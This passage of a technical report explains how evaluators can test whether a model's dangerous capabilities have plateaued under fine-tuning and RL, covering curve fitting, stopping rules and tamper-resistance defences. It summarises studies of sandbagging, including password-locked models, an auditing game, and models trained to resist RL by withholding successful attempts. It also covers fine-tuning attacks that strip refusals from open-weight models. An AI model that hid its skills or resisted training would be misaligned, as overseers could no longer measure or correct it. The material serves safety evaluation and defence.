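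These predictions were easier than they look from the compute budgets, because both models made most of their gains early. In the 8-billion-parameter run, B was 1.70 and C<sub>mid</sub> was about 10,900 GPU-hours. By that curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next 50,000 added about 5% of the total. The larger model had made about 90% of its gain when the fitting period ended. Both fits show that a sigmoid can describe the last part of a climb, but they are weaker evidence that an evaluator could have predicted the ceiling from halfway up. A run that allowed longer answers was probably a harder case because it rose more slowly, and a fit to its first half still predicted the rest.

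The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. Researchers often describe pre-training with a power law, which here has the form R = A − D/C<sup>B</sup>, where D is a constant. A power law fitted to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. When Khatri and colleagues left out the scores below 5,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling fell to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases. The two formulas are nearly the same at high compute, so the disagreement comes from how they fit the early scores.

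The sigmoid fits also depended on choices about the data and the search range. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because scores in that period often levelled off too soon or moved erratically. They searched for the ceiling, A, only between 0.45 and 0.80, so they could not have found one above 80%, though their estimates were well below that limit. Evaluators who copy the method should widen the range, since a dangerous ceiling may lie outside it.

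Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so Khatri and colleagues allow an error of 0.02. This margin is reasonable for their setting, where each point on the curve is based on 16,000 attempts. A test with 100 tasks and a handful of checkpoints would need a much wider margin. The margin also applies only to one recipe, because changes to the training method can raise or lower the ceiling.

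### Two curves that fit equally well

Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions on problems from the same collection as the training problems, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the adversary's tasks may differ from the training tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined how well such curves predict scores on other tests.

They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They fitted curves to five benchmarks up to step 200 and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Three of the benchmarks covered mathematics, one programming and one planning. Besides the sigmoid, they used a log-linear law:

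R = R<sub>0</sub> + B<sub>lin</sub> × log(C/C<sub>ref</sub>)

Here B<sub>lin</sub> is the slope and C<sub>ref</sub> is the compute at which the line passes through R<sub>0</sub>. Every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, so this law has no plateau and eventually predicts impossible scores above 100%. It can still be accurate over the range of compute available to an evaluator.

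Up to step 200, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, they explained 98.1% and 98.2% of the variation in the scores of the model trained on mathematics alone. After step 200, that model followed the log-linear law more closely. The model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. The sigmoid did better for that model on most benchmarks and on the average. At step 200, an evaluator could not have told from the quality of the fits whether a model would level off.

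Predictions were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning, and more reliable for the average of the five benchmarks than for individual benchmarks. This is a drawback for safety testing, because one dangerous skill may matter more than the average.

Some of the fitted ceilings were implausible. For the model trained on mathematics alone, the programming score rose from 29.4% to 35.3% by step 200, but the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed, and the fitted midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours away. For the other model, the same scores on that benchmark gave a ceiling of 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. With a danger line at 45%, the choice of unit would have determined whether the estimated ceiling was above it.

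Cheng and colleagues warn that the fitted values do not establish long-run ceilings. They also show mathematically that both laws can approximate the same training process over a limited range. A law can therefore fit closely within that range even if the process behaves very differently beyond it.

Evaluators can limit the forecast to the adversary's budget and publish both the log-linear and sigmoid estimates. Suppose the score is 40% after $32,000 of training and has been rising by 4 points per doubling of spending. An adversary with $1 million could double that spending almost five times, so the log-linear law gives a score of about 60%, while the sigmoid might give 48%. If both scores are below the danger threshold, the choice between the laws doesn't matter. The log-linear law usually gives the higher, more cautious estimate, except near the start of an S-shaped curve, where the gains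 are still growing.

### OpenAI's estimate for repeated attempts

A formula can also rule out a ceiling before anyone fits it. OpenAI wanted to know how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. Its researchers fitted this formula to the scores they had:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>k<sup>a</sup></sup>)

Here k is the number of attempts and p is the chance of success on a single attempt. If a is 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. If a is less than 1, later attempts add less because the model tends to repeat its earlier mistakes. In effect, k real attempts are equivalent to k<sup>a</sup> independent ones.

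The fit gave an estimate of 367 attempts. OpenAI did not publish p or a, but p = 0.2 and a = 0.31 would give the same answer. With those values, 367 attempts would be equivalent to only about six independent ones. If the attempts had been independent, the model would have reached 75% in seven attempts.

OpenAI considers this many attempts feasible for a well-resourced group working offline, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. Someone trying to avoid detection would probably not make that many attempts against a live system.

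The formula approaches 100% as k grows, whatever the values of p and a. It therefore gives a number of attempts for reaching any target below 100%, even if some challenges are beyond the model. To allow for a lower ceiling, an evaluator could replace the 100 with an unknown limit L and estimate that too. The next table compares the curve above with one in which L is 60, p is one third and a is 0.37.

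| Attempts | Limit of 100% | Limit of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| 12 | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| 367 | 75.1% | 58.4% |

The two curves differ by at most about half a point over the first 12 attempts, far less than the noise in any real test of this size. Adding L to the formula would therefore have helped only if the researchers had also run many more attempts. For a worst-case estimate, a limit of 100% is at least cautious. It becomes misleading when someone cites a large number like 367 as evidence that the target is out of reach, because the number depends just as much on the shape of the formula.

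More attempts at the unsolved tasks would give better evidence. If a model fails a task 12 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, using a 95% confidence bound. Cheng and colleagues made 1,024 attempts at each problem in one experiment and calculate that a problem with no successes could still have a success rate of 0.29%. At that rate, an adversary would have about a two-in-three chance of solving the problem in 367 attempts.

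### A stopping rule

If evaluators stop when the gain is not statistically significant, a weaker test lets them stop sooner. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, they would miss a real 5-point gain at least 85% of the time and could stop almost at once. They should instead stop only when an equivalence test shows that the last doubling added less than an amount they chose beforehand. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such tests with limits fixed in advance. It also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to check that the procedure does not find a difference where there is none.

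Before the first run, the evaluators should write down the danger line, the adversary's budget, the smallest gain that matters and the power of the test. They can then stop adding to the budget when all of the following are true:

- The steep part of the curve is behind them, and the test still has unsolved tasks that an expert can solve.
- For two doublings in a row, the upper confidence limit on the gain is below the smallest gain that matters.
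- The score, with its margin of error and the estimated remainder added, is still below the danger line.

They can also stop if the score is clearly above the danger line, because no plateau is then necessary.

The smallest gain that matters depends on how far the score is from the danger line. Suppose the line is at 50% and the model scores 38% on 300 tasks with six attempts at each. With the same assumptions about noise as before, the standard error of the score is 2 points and the one-sided 95% margin is 3.3 points. The gap to the line is 12 points, so subtracting the margin leaves 8.7 points for the remainder. If the evaluators cautiously take B to be 0.5, the remainder is 2.4 times the last gain, so the last gain has to be less than 3.6 points.

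In a paired comparison on these tasks, the standard error of the gain is 1.4 points, and the upper confidence limit is about 2.3 points above the measured gain. A doubling therefore passes if the measured gain is 1.3 points or less. A truly flat curve passes 83% of the time, and one still gaining 3.6 points per doubling passes 5% of the time.

With 100 tasks, the evaluators would need about 105 attempts at each to reach 80% power, or 10,500 attempts per checkpoint, compared with 1,800 for the larger set. More attempts cannot remove the uncertainty about whether these tasks are typical. When a model is close to the danger line, writing more tasks is usually better than running more attempts.

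Two flat doublings in a row are necessary because the evaluators check the curve repeatedly. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a plateau, five independent checks have a 23% chance of doing so at least once. A single lucky score is especially likely to mislead because it makes the next gain look small.

Evaluators will often run out of money before a test meets these conditions. They should then report that the curve was still rising and how many more doublings of the budget would take it to the danger line. If that line is 50%, a model that scores 38% and gains 4 points per doubling would reach it after three more doublings, at eight times the budget. If the adversary can spend that much, the evaluators should assume that the model can reach the danger line.

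## Plateaus caused by the training recipe, the data or the model's own behaviour

A curve can pass every check for flatness and still level off well below what an adversary could reach. The score depends on the training recipe, the training data, the test and the model's own behaviour, as well as its underlying ability, and any of these can keep the score low. Defences that a developer builds in to stop fine-tuning can do the same. Evaluators can test whether a plateau is false by changing one part of the procedure, keeping the rest fixed, and seeing whether the score starts to rise again.

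### Recipes with different ceilings

Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to RL runs and compared the ceilings of different recipes. One of the largest differences came from numerical precision. RL systems often use one program to generate the model's attempts and another to update its weights. The two programs round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token, and the training formula depends on the ratio of those probabilities. When the researchers used more precise, 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. If the threshold for dangerous performance were 55%, an evaluator using the less precise setup would have wrongly placed the model's ceiling below it.

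The choice of loss, the formula that turns graded attempts into changes to the weights, also affected the performance ceiling. Two newer losses had much higher ceilings than the widely used one the researchers started with. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first. An evaluator who picks a recipe by running short trials may therefore choose one with which the model learns quickly but levels off early.

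Khatri and colleagues made most of these comparisons with runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, so the ceilings are extrapolations. They then combined the best choices into one recipe and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached similar ceilings. Under the combined recipe, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. A flaw that lowers performance by nine points in one recipe may have almost no effect in another, so evaluators can't look up how much a setting matters. Starting from a published recipe that has kept improving at large compute budgets, then repeating the test with a very different one, is safer.

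Small batches caused another kind of false plateau. The model kept improving on new problems from the same collection as its training problems, but its scores on outside benchmarks stalled. Evaluators can detect this by plotting the model's score on such new problems alongside its dangerous-capability score. If only the dangerous-capability score is flat, the model is still learning, and a different batch size or set of training tasks may help that learning carry over to the dangerous-capability test.

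### Stalled runs that recovered

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs. Towards the end of the first run, the model's scores became unstable and fell. The team reset part of the training system and kept the rest of the setup the same, and the scores rose again.

Many RL recipes penalise the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which keeps training stable. As the model learns, this penalty can grow until it cancels most of the benefit of further changes. The reset replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model and cleared the stored information about past updates that guides the size of each new one.

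Gains levelled off again after the fifth run. This time the team doubled the attempts per problem from 16 to 32 and made two more resets, and scores began rising again. Because the team made both changes, it is unclear which one caused the recovery.

RL can also stall because the model's answers become too alike. Training reinforces whatever worked, so the model may settle on a narrow set of answers before it has found better ones. Researchers call this entropy collapse, where entropy measures how varied the outputs are. Evaluators can record the entropy and the distance from the reference copy throughout training. If the score flattens as the entropy collapses or the distance jumps, they should suspect the training recipe before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

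In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from a similar NVIDIA model whose performance had levelled off after 3,000 steps of a recipe called ProRL. They continued training it in two separate runs, one with the old recipe's 16 attempts per problem and one with 512.

| Further training | Attempts generated | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
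| 16 per problem, 134 hours | 10.4 million | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 per problem, 98 hours | 11.2 million | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 per problem, 174 hours | 20.0 million | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Performance could still rise past the plateau, but only slightly. The longest run used about 11,000 GPU-hours, or $50,000 at the earlier price of $4.50 per GPU-hour, and gained one to two points on each group of tests. On some individual benchmarks, neither method made consistent progress. After equal computing time, the average advantage of 512 attempts was only a third of a point. This difference was statistically clear because the comparison covered more than 10,000 results, but a test with 100 tasks would almost certainly have missed it. Such a gain would affect a release decision only if the model was already very close to the danger threshold.

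The comparison is still a good template for a saturation test. Liu and colleagues took the model that had plateaued and trained it further in two runs, one with the old recipe and one with a new one, using similar amounts of computing time. Without the old-recipe run, they could not have told whether the gains came from the extra attempts or just from more training.

### Tasks the model almost never solves

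More attempts help because RL learns by comparing them. In a common form of RL, the model makes several attempts at the same task, each attempt gets a reward, and the update depends on how far that reward is from the group's average:

A<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt i, and A<sub>i</sub> is its advantage. If the model solves a task once in 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.94 and each failure has −0.06. Training then makes the successful approach more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

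The chance of getting at least one success depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |

If the model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, a recipe with 16 attempts per problem rarely produces a correct answer, so the task adds almost nothing to training. In the *BroRL* experiment, 41% of attempts were useful for training with 16 attempts per problem, and 62% with 512. Even 512 attempts are too few for the hardest tasks, and *BroRL* gives this as the reason neither method made consistent progress on some benchmarks.

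Evaluators should therefore report the share of training tasks on which the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If the score is flat and most tasks have only failures, the model has had few successes to learn from. Evaluators can then increase the number of attempts, add easier tasks that use the same skill, or fine-tune the model on a few worked examples so that it succeeds occasionally. If none of this helps, the model may lack knowledge that RL cannot supply. *Scaling Up RL* gives this as one explanation for puzzle categories where the model made no meaningful progress.

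### Whether RL adds abilities or reweights them

Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes solutions it could already produce more likely. This affects how evaluators should interpret an RL plateau. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, its results are limited by the share of problems the original model can solve at least once in a very large number of attempts.

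Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL reweights solutions a model can already produce. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while pass@256 fell.

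With enough attempts, a model might reach the right numerical answer by guessing, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The original model had produced at least one sound solution to most of these problems. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have produced them itself.

The main objection, reported in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), is that many studies stop RL after a few hundred steps, before new abilities have had time to appear. The original ProRL study trained for about 2,000 steps and, as Khatri and colleagues summarise it, found solution strategies that the starting model did not have. Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, which helped slightly, but the original model still outperformed the trained one in the end.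 They leave open whether much more RL would change the result.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in October 2026. After RL, their models usually had a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. The planning task BoxNet was an exception. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics raised its BoxNet pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. A Gemma model trained on the same problems also had a higher pass@1024, although its pass@1 fell. Adding programming problems to the Qwen model's training data reversed the change in its pass@1024 on a programming benchmark.

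They also compared the methods that the Qwen model used before and after training, with 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 responses to that question. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because a method that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

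Wider coverage doesn't require new abilities. Suppose RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 1%. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts then rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the model could already solve the problem before RL. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage. The BoxNet result is therefore consistent with RL either teaching new abilities or making existing strategies more likely. The distinction matters less than it seems for a misuse estimate, because an adversary with 1,024 attempts would solve more BoxNet tasks with the trained model in either case.

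On tasks where coverage narrows, however, someone who can retry hundreds of times may do better with the original model, so evaluators should measure its pass@k too.

Comparing the trained model with the original can also expose a false plateau in single-attempt performance. Yue and colleagues trained a model with six RL methods, and each time the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. When a trained model levels off that far below what the original can reach with repeated attempts, the plateau is weak evidence of its potential. Better training might close much of the gap. The original model's pass@256 is only a rough guide to the limit, however, since BoxNet shows that training can raise coverage too.

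### Examples that are too weak

SFT has no exploration problem because the evaluators supply the answers, so its plateau depends on how good those answers are. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The fine-tuned models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their full capability, no matter how many of its answers they trained on.

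An evaluator who kept doubling a dataset whose quality limits the model's score would see an ordinary plateau. Evaluators can check for this by keeping the number of examples fixed and improving their quality, for instance by having an expert correct them. If the score rises, the data was limiting it. Training on solutions from a stronger model can also raise the plateau. Yue and colleagues found that this improved a model's success rate across the range of attempt counts they tested.

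Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions from that test, because examples from a weaker model may not bring out everything a stronger one can do.

### Models that hide a skill

A model may also score low because it withholds a skill, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. Withheld skills are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows the models' true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Researchers can measure the true ability with the password, then check how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password.

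They tested four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

- **SFT on good examples** worked very well. For tasks that required long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because one letter carries so little information. The scores for explaining mistakes improved but never reached the true level.
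- **SFT on part of the hidden material** often unlocked the rest. Examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. Examples from a subject where the model had never hidden anything were much less effective.
- **RL** recovered most of the performance in writing code and explaining mistakes. It failed in mathematics when the model's visible performance was so poor that it almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce.

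The mathematics result is the clearest example here of a false plateau, because the model's performance with the password shows that it already had the skill. RL combined with SFT on examples of intermediate quality often did better than RL alone, which supports giving a stalled model worked examples before trying RL again.

These results may not carry over to natural cases, because researchers had trained the models to follow a simple rule about when to perform well, and fine-tuning may undo such a rule more easily than a habit that developed in some other way. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to hide skills from the start, unlocking those skills took two to four times as much data, though still little overall.

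### How well training exposes sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) turned the problem into a contest between two teams. A red team at AISI and other organisations prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a separate blue team had to identify them. With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three models that were not underperforming, and it missed an underperforming model that convincingly imitated a weaker one.

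In a second round, the blue team could fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained a model on one correct example from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. Later analysis showed that this restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The blue team had identified one of them this way, but ran out of time to apply the method to the tool-use task where the other underperformed.

Other kinds of training were much less reliable. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered none of the missing performance. Training them on unrelated tests helped with a model that underperformed broadly, but not with one that underperformed selectively. Testing a model after only removing its refusals would therefore offer little protection against sandbagging. OpenAI's capability training for gpt-oss was closer to the training that worked here, though it used reinforcement learning rather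 than supervised fine-tuning.

Even with training, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly, because honest models improved too, one of them by ten points on a set of science questions. The size of a gain was also misleading. Training raised one underperforming model's score on a hacking test by about 35 points, although its password raised it by only 13. Part of the extra gain may be luck, since the team kept the training pass with the highest score on the test itself.

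False alarms are a serious problem when deciding whether a model is deceptive, but they matter much less when estimating how dangerous it could become. An adversary benefits from the ten-point gain whether the model had been hiding the ability or had just learnt it. Evaluators running a saturation test can therefore fine-tune every model on correct examples of the dangerous task without first proving that it is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for now, but warn that it may be harder to elicit full performance from models that sandbag for reasons of their own than from those in their experiment.

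A score far below chance is one warning sign that is easier to check for. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives a score of about 25%, so a much lower score suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. With 100 questions, there is only about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing. But a score at or above chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers prompted small models to underperform, and none of the 12 combinations they tested produced a score significantly below chance.

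### Models that resist RL

A model has some control over its own RL training because it learns only from the attempts it makes. If it never tries the successful approach, RL cannot reinforce that approach. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could block its own improvement in this way. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform on programming or biology tasks, then tried to recover the lost performance with RL.

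Some versions resisted RL, and one stayed well below its normal score on a programming benchmark for more than 500 steps. A model that had only been instructed to underperform, with no special training, returned to its normal score within 100 steps. On multiple-choice biology questions, one version rose from 25% to over 50%, while another stayed flat. More attempts per question did not help the flat one, although they can help a model that is trying but struggles to find a solution. In a test where the models could search for information, a resistant version got worse at the biology questions even though RL rewarded correct answers.

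These flat curves look like those of a model that can't do the task. To distinguish the two cases, Jang and colleagues ran a control. They applied the same RL procedure to the unaltered model, or to the altered model in situations where it was not holding back, and the scores rose. Evaluators of a real model rarely have an unaltered version to compare, but they can run the recipe on a similar model or on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the recipe works there and fails only on the dangerous task, they have a reason to investigate. This pattern does not prove resistance, because the model may lack the knowledge for that task.

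SFT on correct examples quickly removed the resistance. On the biology questions, the model matched an unaltered, RL-trained model after ten training steps. On a programming task, the most resistant version recovered in about 100 steps. The researchers took the examples for that task from a smaller model and kept only high-quality answers. This suggests that filtered answers from weaker models could be used to test the most capable models, for which no stronger teacher exists. Greenblatt and colleagues' weak examples failed, probably because many of them were wrong.

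Correct examples are harder to get for laboratory work than for hacking, and no expert can demonstrate a skill beyond human ability. Evidence against sandbagging is therefore weakest for these skills, where it would be most valuable.

The experiments show that resistance is possible, but they don't show that it is common, because Jang and colleagues trained it into their models. They also found that current leading models could reason explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, but this falls far short of holding back through a whole RL run. Another model could reliably distinguish the trained models from weaker honest ones by reading only their final outputs. Transcripts were far less useful to the blue team in the auditing game, where the red team was trying to mislead it.

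### When several methods agree

Evaluators will be more confident in a plateau if several methods reach about the same level, especially if the methods are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The six RL methods that Yue and colleagues tested finished within about one and a half points of one another, but all remained far below the original model's pass@256. All six used the same training problems and the same number of attempts, so their agreement showed only that changing the RL method did not help.

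A better set would combine methods with different weaknesses. RL fails when the model has no successes to learn from, SFT fails when the examples are poor, and repeated attempts fail when the model keeps making the same mistake. Changing a model's internal workings may add another check. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that switching off selected parts of a sandbagging model recovered some of its hidden performance and had little effect when it was not sandbagging. This method involves no training on the task, so it does not depend on good examples or successful attempts.

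Suppose each of three methods has a 20% chance of badly underestimating a model. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. If there is also a 10% chance of a flaw that affects all of them, such as a broken grader or a field of knowledge missing from all the training data, that chance rises to nearly 11%. A fourth method with the same flaw would barely reduce it. Evaluators would gain more by having another team write new tasks or collect new data.

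Agreement between different methods can make particular causes of a false plateau unlikely, but a better method may still exist. When the methods disagree, evaluators should use the highest score, not the average.

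## Safeguards that delay adaptation

Developers of open-weight models can try to make the weights hard to adapt. Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights. Ordinary refusal training provides very little tamper resistance, since a short round of further training removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals.

A safeguard can lower the ceiling, so that the adversary's score levels off at a safer level however much compute they use. Or it can increase the compute needed to reach the same ceiling, which only delays the adversary. In the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, the first kind of safeguard reduces the ceiling A, and the second increases the midpoint C<sub>mid</sub>.

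At small budgets, a safeguard that delays a model's gains is easy to confuse with one that reduces them. The invented model from earlier scores 12% at release and is dangerous at 50%. Suppose one safeguard multiplies the budget needed to reach every score by eight, and another halves the gain from any budget.

| Adaptation budget | No safeguard | Eightfold delay | Gains halved |
|---|---|---|---|
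| $8,000 | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| $32,000 | 54% | 26% | 33% |
| $64,000 | 60% | 35% | 36% |
| $256,000 | 64% | 54% | 38% |

An evaluator who stopped at $32,000 would prefer the safeguard that delays adaptation. At $256,000, however, the delayed model is past the danger line, while the other is still far below it. A long enough delay can also produce a false plateau, because the curve stays almost flat across every budget the evaluator can afford.

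### How developers build resistance in

Zloczower and colleagues classified fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning, twelve of them published since 2025. Twelve of the fifteen use what the researchers call anchoring, which tries to keep harmful behaviour out of reach of training. Some train the model to keep refusing while its weights or internal signals change slightly. Others scramble the internal signals that harmful requests produce, so that later training has less to build on. If anchoring worked completely, the curve for harmful behaviour would stay flat at every budget.

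The other three are self-destruction defences, which let harmful training proceed but make it damage the model's other abilities. One of them, CTRAP, simulates a step of harmful training and then trains the resulting model to output a meaningless error token in ordinary conversation. If this worked, harmful training would make the model less competent as it became more compliant, so its score on any task that needs skill would stay low.

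Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data. An adversary then has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which should take more training than removing its refusals. Performance would start lower and rise more slowly during adaptation, but its maximum would fall only if the adversary could not get the missing material.

Zloczower and colleagues expected all fifteen defences to weaken under longer training, because each one protects against a limited attack. Several train the model to minimise a version of this loss:

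L(θ) = max<sub>δ in Δ</sub> L<sub>align</sub>(θ + δ) + λ L<sub>c</sub>(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and δ is a change from a limited set Δ. L<sub>align</sub> is high when the model is unsafe or unhelpful, L<sub>c</sub> is high when it does badly on ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much the ordinary tasks count. Minimising this loss makes the model safe under the worst change in Δ, but the formula doesn't constrain larger changes, and an adversary who keeps training will eventually make one. Defences that simulate a short attack have a similar gap, since a real attack can run for longer. Both kinds of defence might still hold against larger changes or longer attacks, but the formulas don't guarantee it, so someone has to test them.

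### Training for longer

Early defences did badly when other researchers tested them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and described it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in the paper's own evaluation. Four months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise. According to a summary by Zloczower and colleagues, changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data overturned the original conclusions.

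According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while tests by others find that the most resistant defences last several hundred training steps. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still large for the largest claims.

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker changes only the length of training. They applied six of the fifteen defences to each of four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples for three epochs (passes through the data) at each of three learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights. This gave 72 defended runs, and they trained the undefended models the same way for comparison.

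The researchers saved 21 checkpoints per run, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. At each checkpoint, a separate model graded, from 0 to 1, how useful the answers to 1,000 new harmful requests were for the harmful purpose. The researchers measured general capability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score of Llama-2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while the model's general capability improved. At the same learning rate, the six defended Llama-3.1 models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

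The Llama-3.1 result is the most informative, because the undefended model shows how much harmfulness the same training can produce. All six defended models finished within 0.013 of that level, so none of the defences noticeably lowered the harmfulness that this attack reached. Finishing above the starting point is a much weaker result, since even an increase of 0.022 counts. The delays were also often short. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

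The exception was VAA, a defence that gives extra weight to the safety examples a model is most likely to forget. On Zephyr, harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any checkpoint or learning rate. But VAA had reduced Zephyr's general capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, so a developer would have to release a much worse model to get this protection. VAA did not protect the other three models nearly as well.

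The experiment used one harmful dataset, one training objective and one random seed per run. Zloczower and colleagues did not test any defence that works mainly by scrambling internal signals, and they had to adapt one of the six defences from a different task. VAA might also fail on Zephyr under longer training than they tried. Most of these limits make the attack weaker than a real one, since an adversary could also change the data and the recipe, so they cast more doubt on VAA's success than on the failures.

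### Why harmfulness and capability belong on the same plot

An attack can make a model more likely to help with harm but less capable of doing so. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked Zephyr protected by CTRAP at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That is a meaningful loss for the attacker, but the model remained fairly capable. With Qwen3 protected by VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, close to the score expected from guessing.

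The second model was breaking down, but a plot of harmfulness alone would show its harmfulness levelling off and then falling, as if the safeguard had recovered. An evaluator who searches for the most harmful-looking answers could make the opposite mistake and count a damaged model as a successful attack.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *TAMPERBENCH* by limiting how much capability an attack may destroy. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trial settings for each combination. From each set of trials, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search could choose a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

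Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale. Allowing a 20% loss raised some scores further. The right limit depends on the adversary, because someone who wants a model for one narrow purpose may not care if it forgets history or law. Evaluators can therefore plot the dangerous-task score and general capability at every budget, and report how the result changes with the permitted loss. The limit matters less when the dangerous-capability test itself requires skill, because a model that can no longer reason will not break into a network even if it no longer refuses to try.

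Even if a test limits how much performance a model can lose during an attack, the safeguard may already have damaged the model before release. A version of Llama-3-8B with TAR had a worst harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% without TAR. About 8 points of the drop came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and attacks still made the models harmful.

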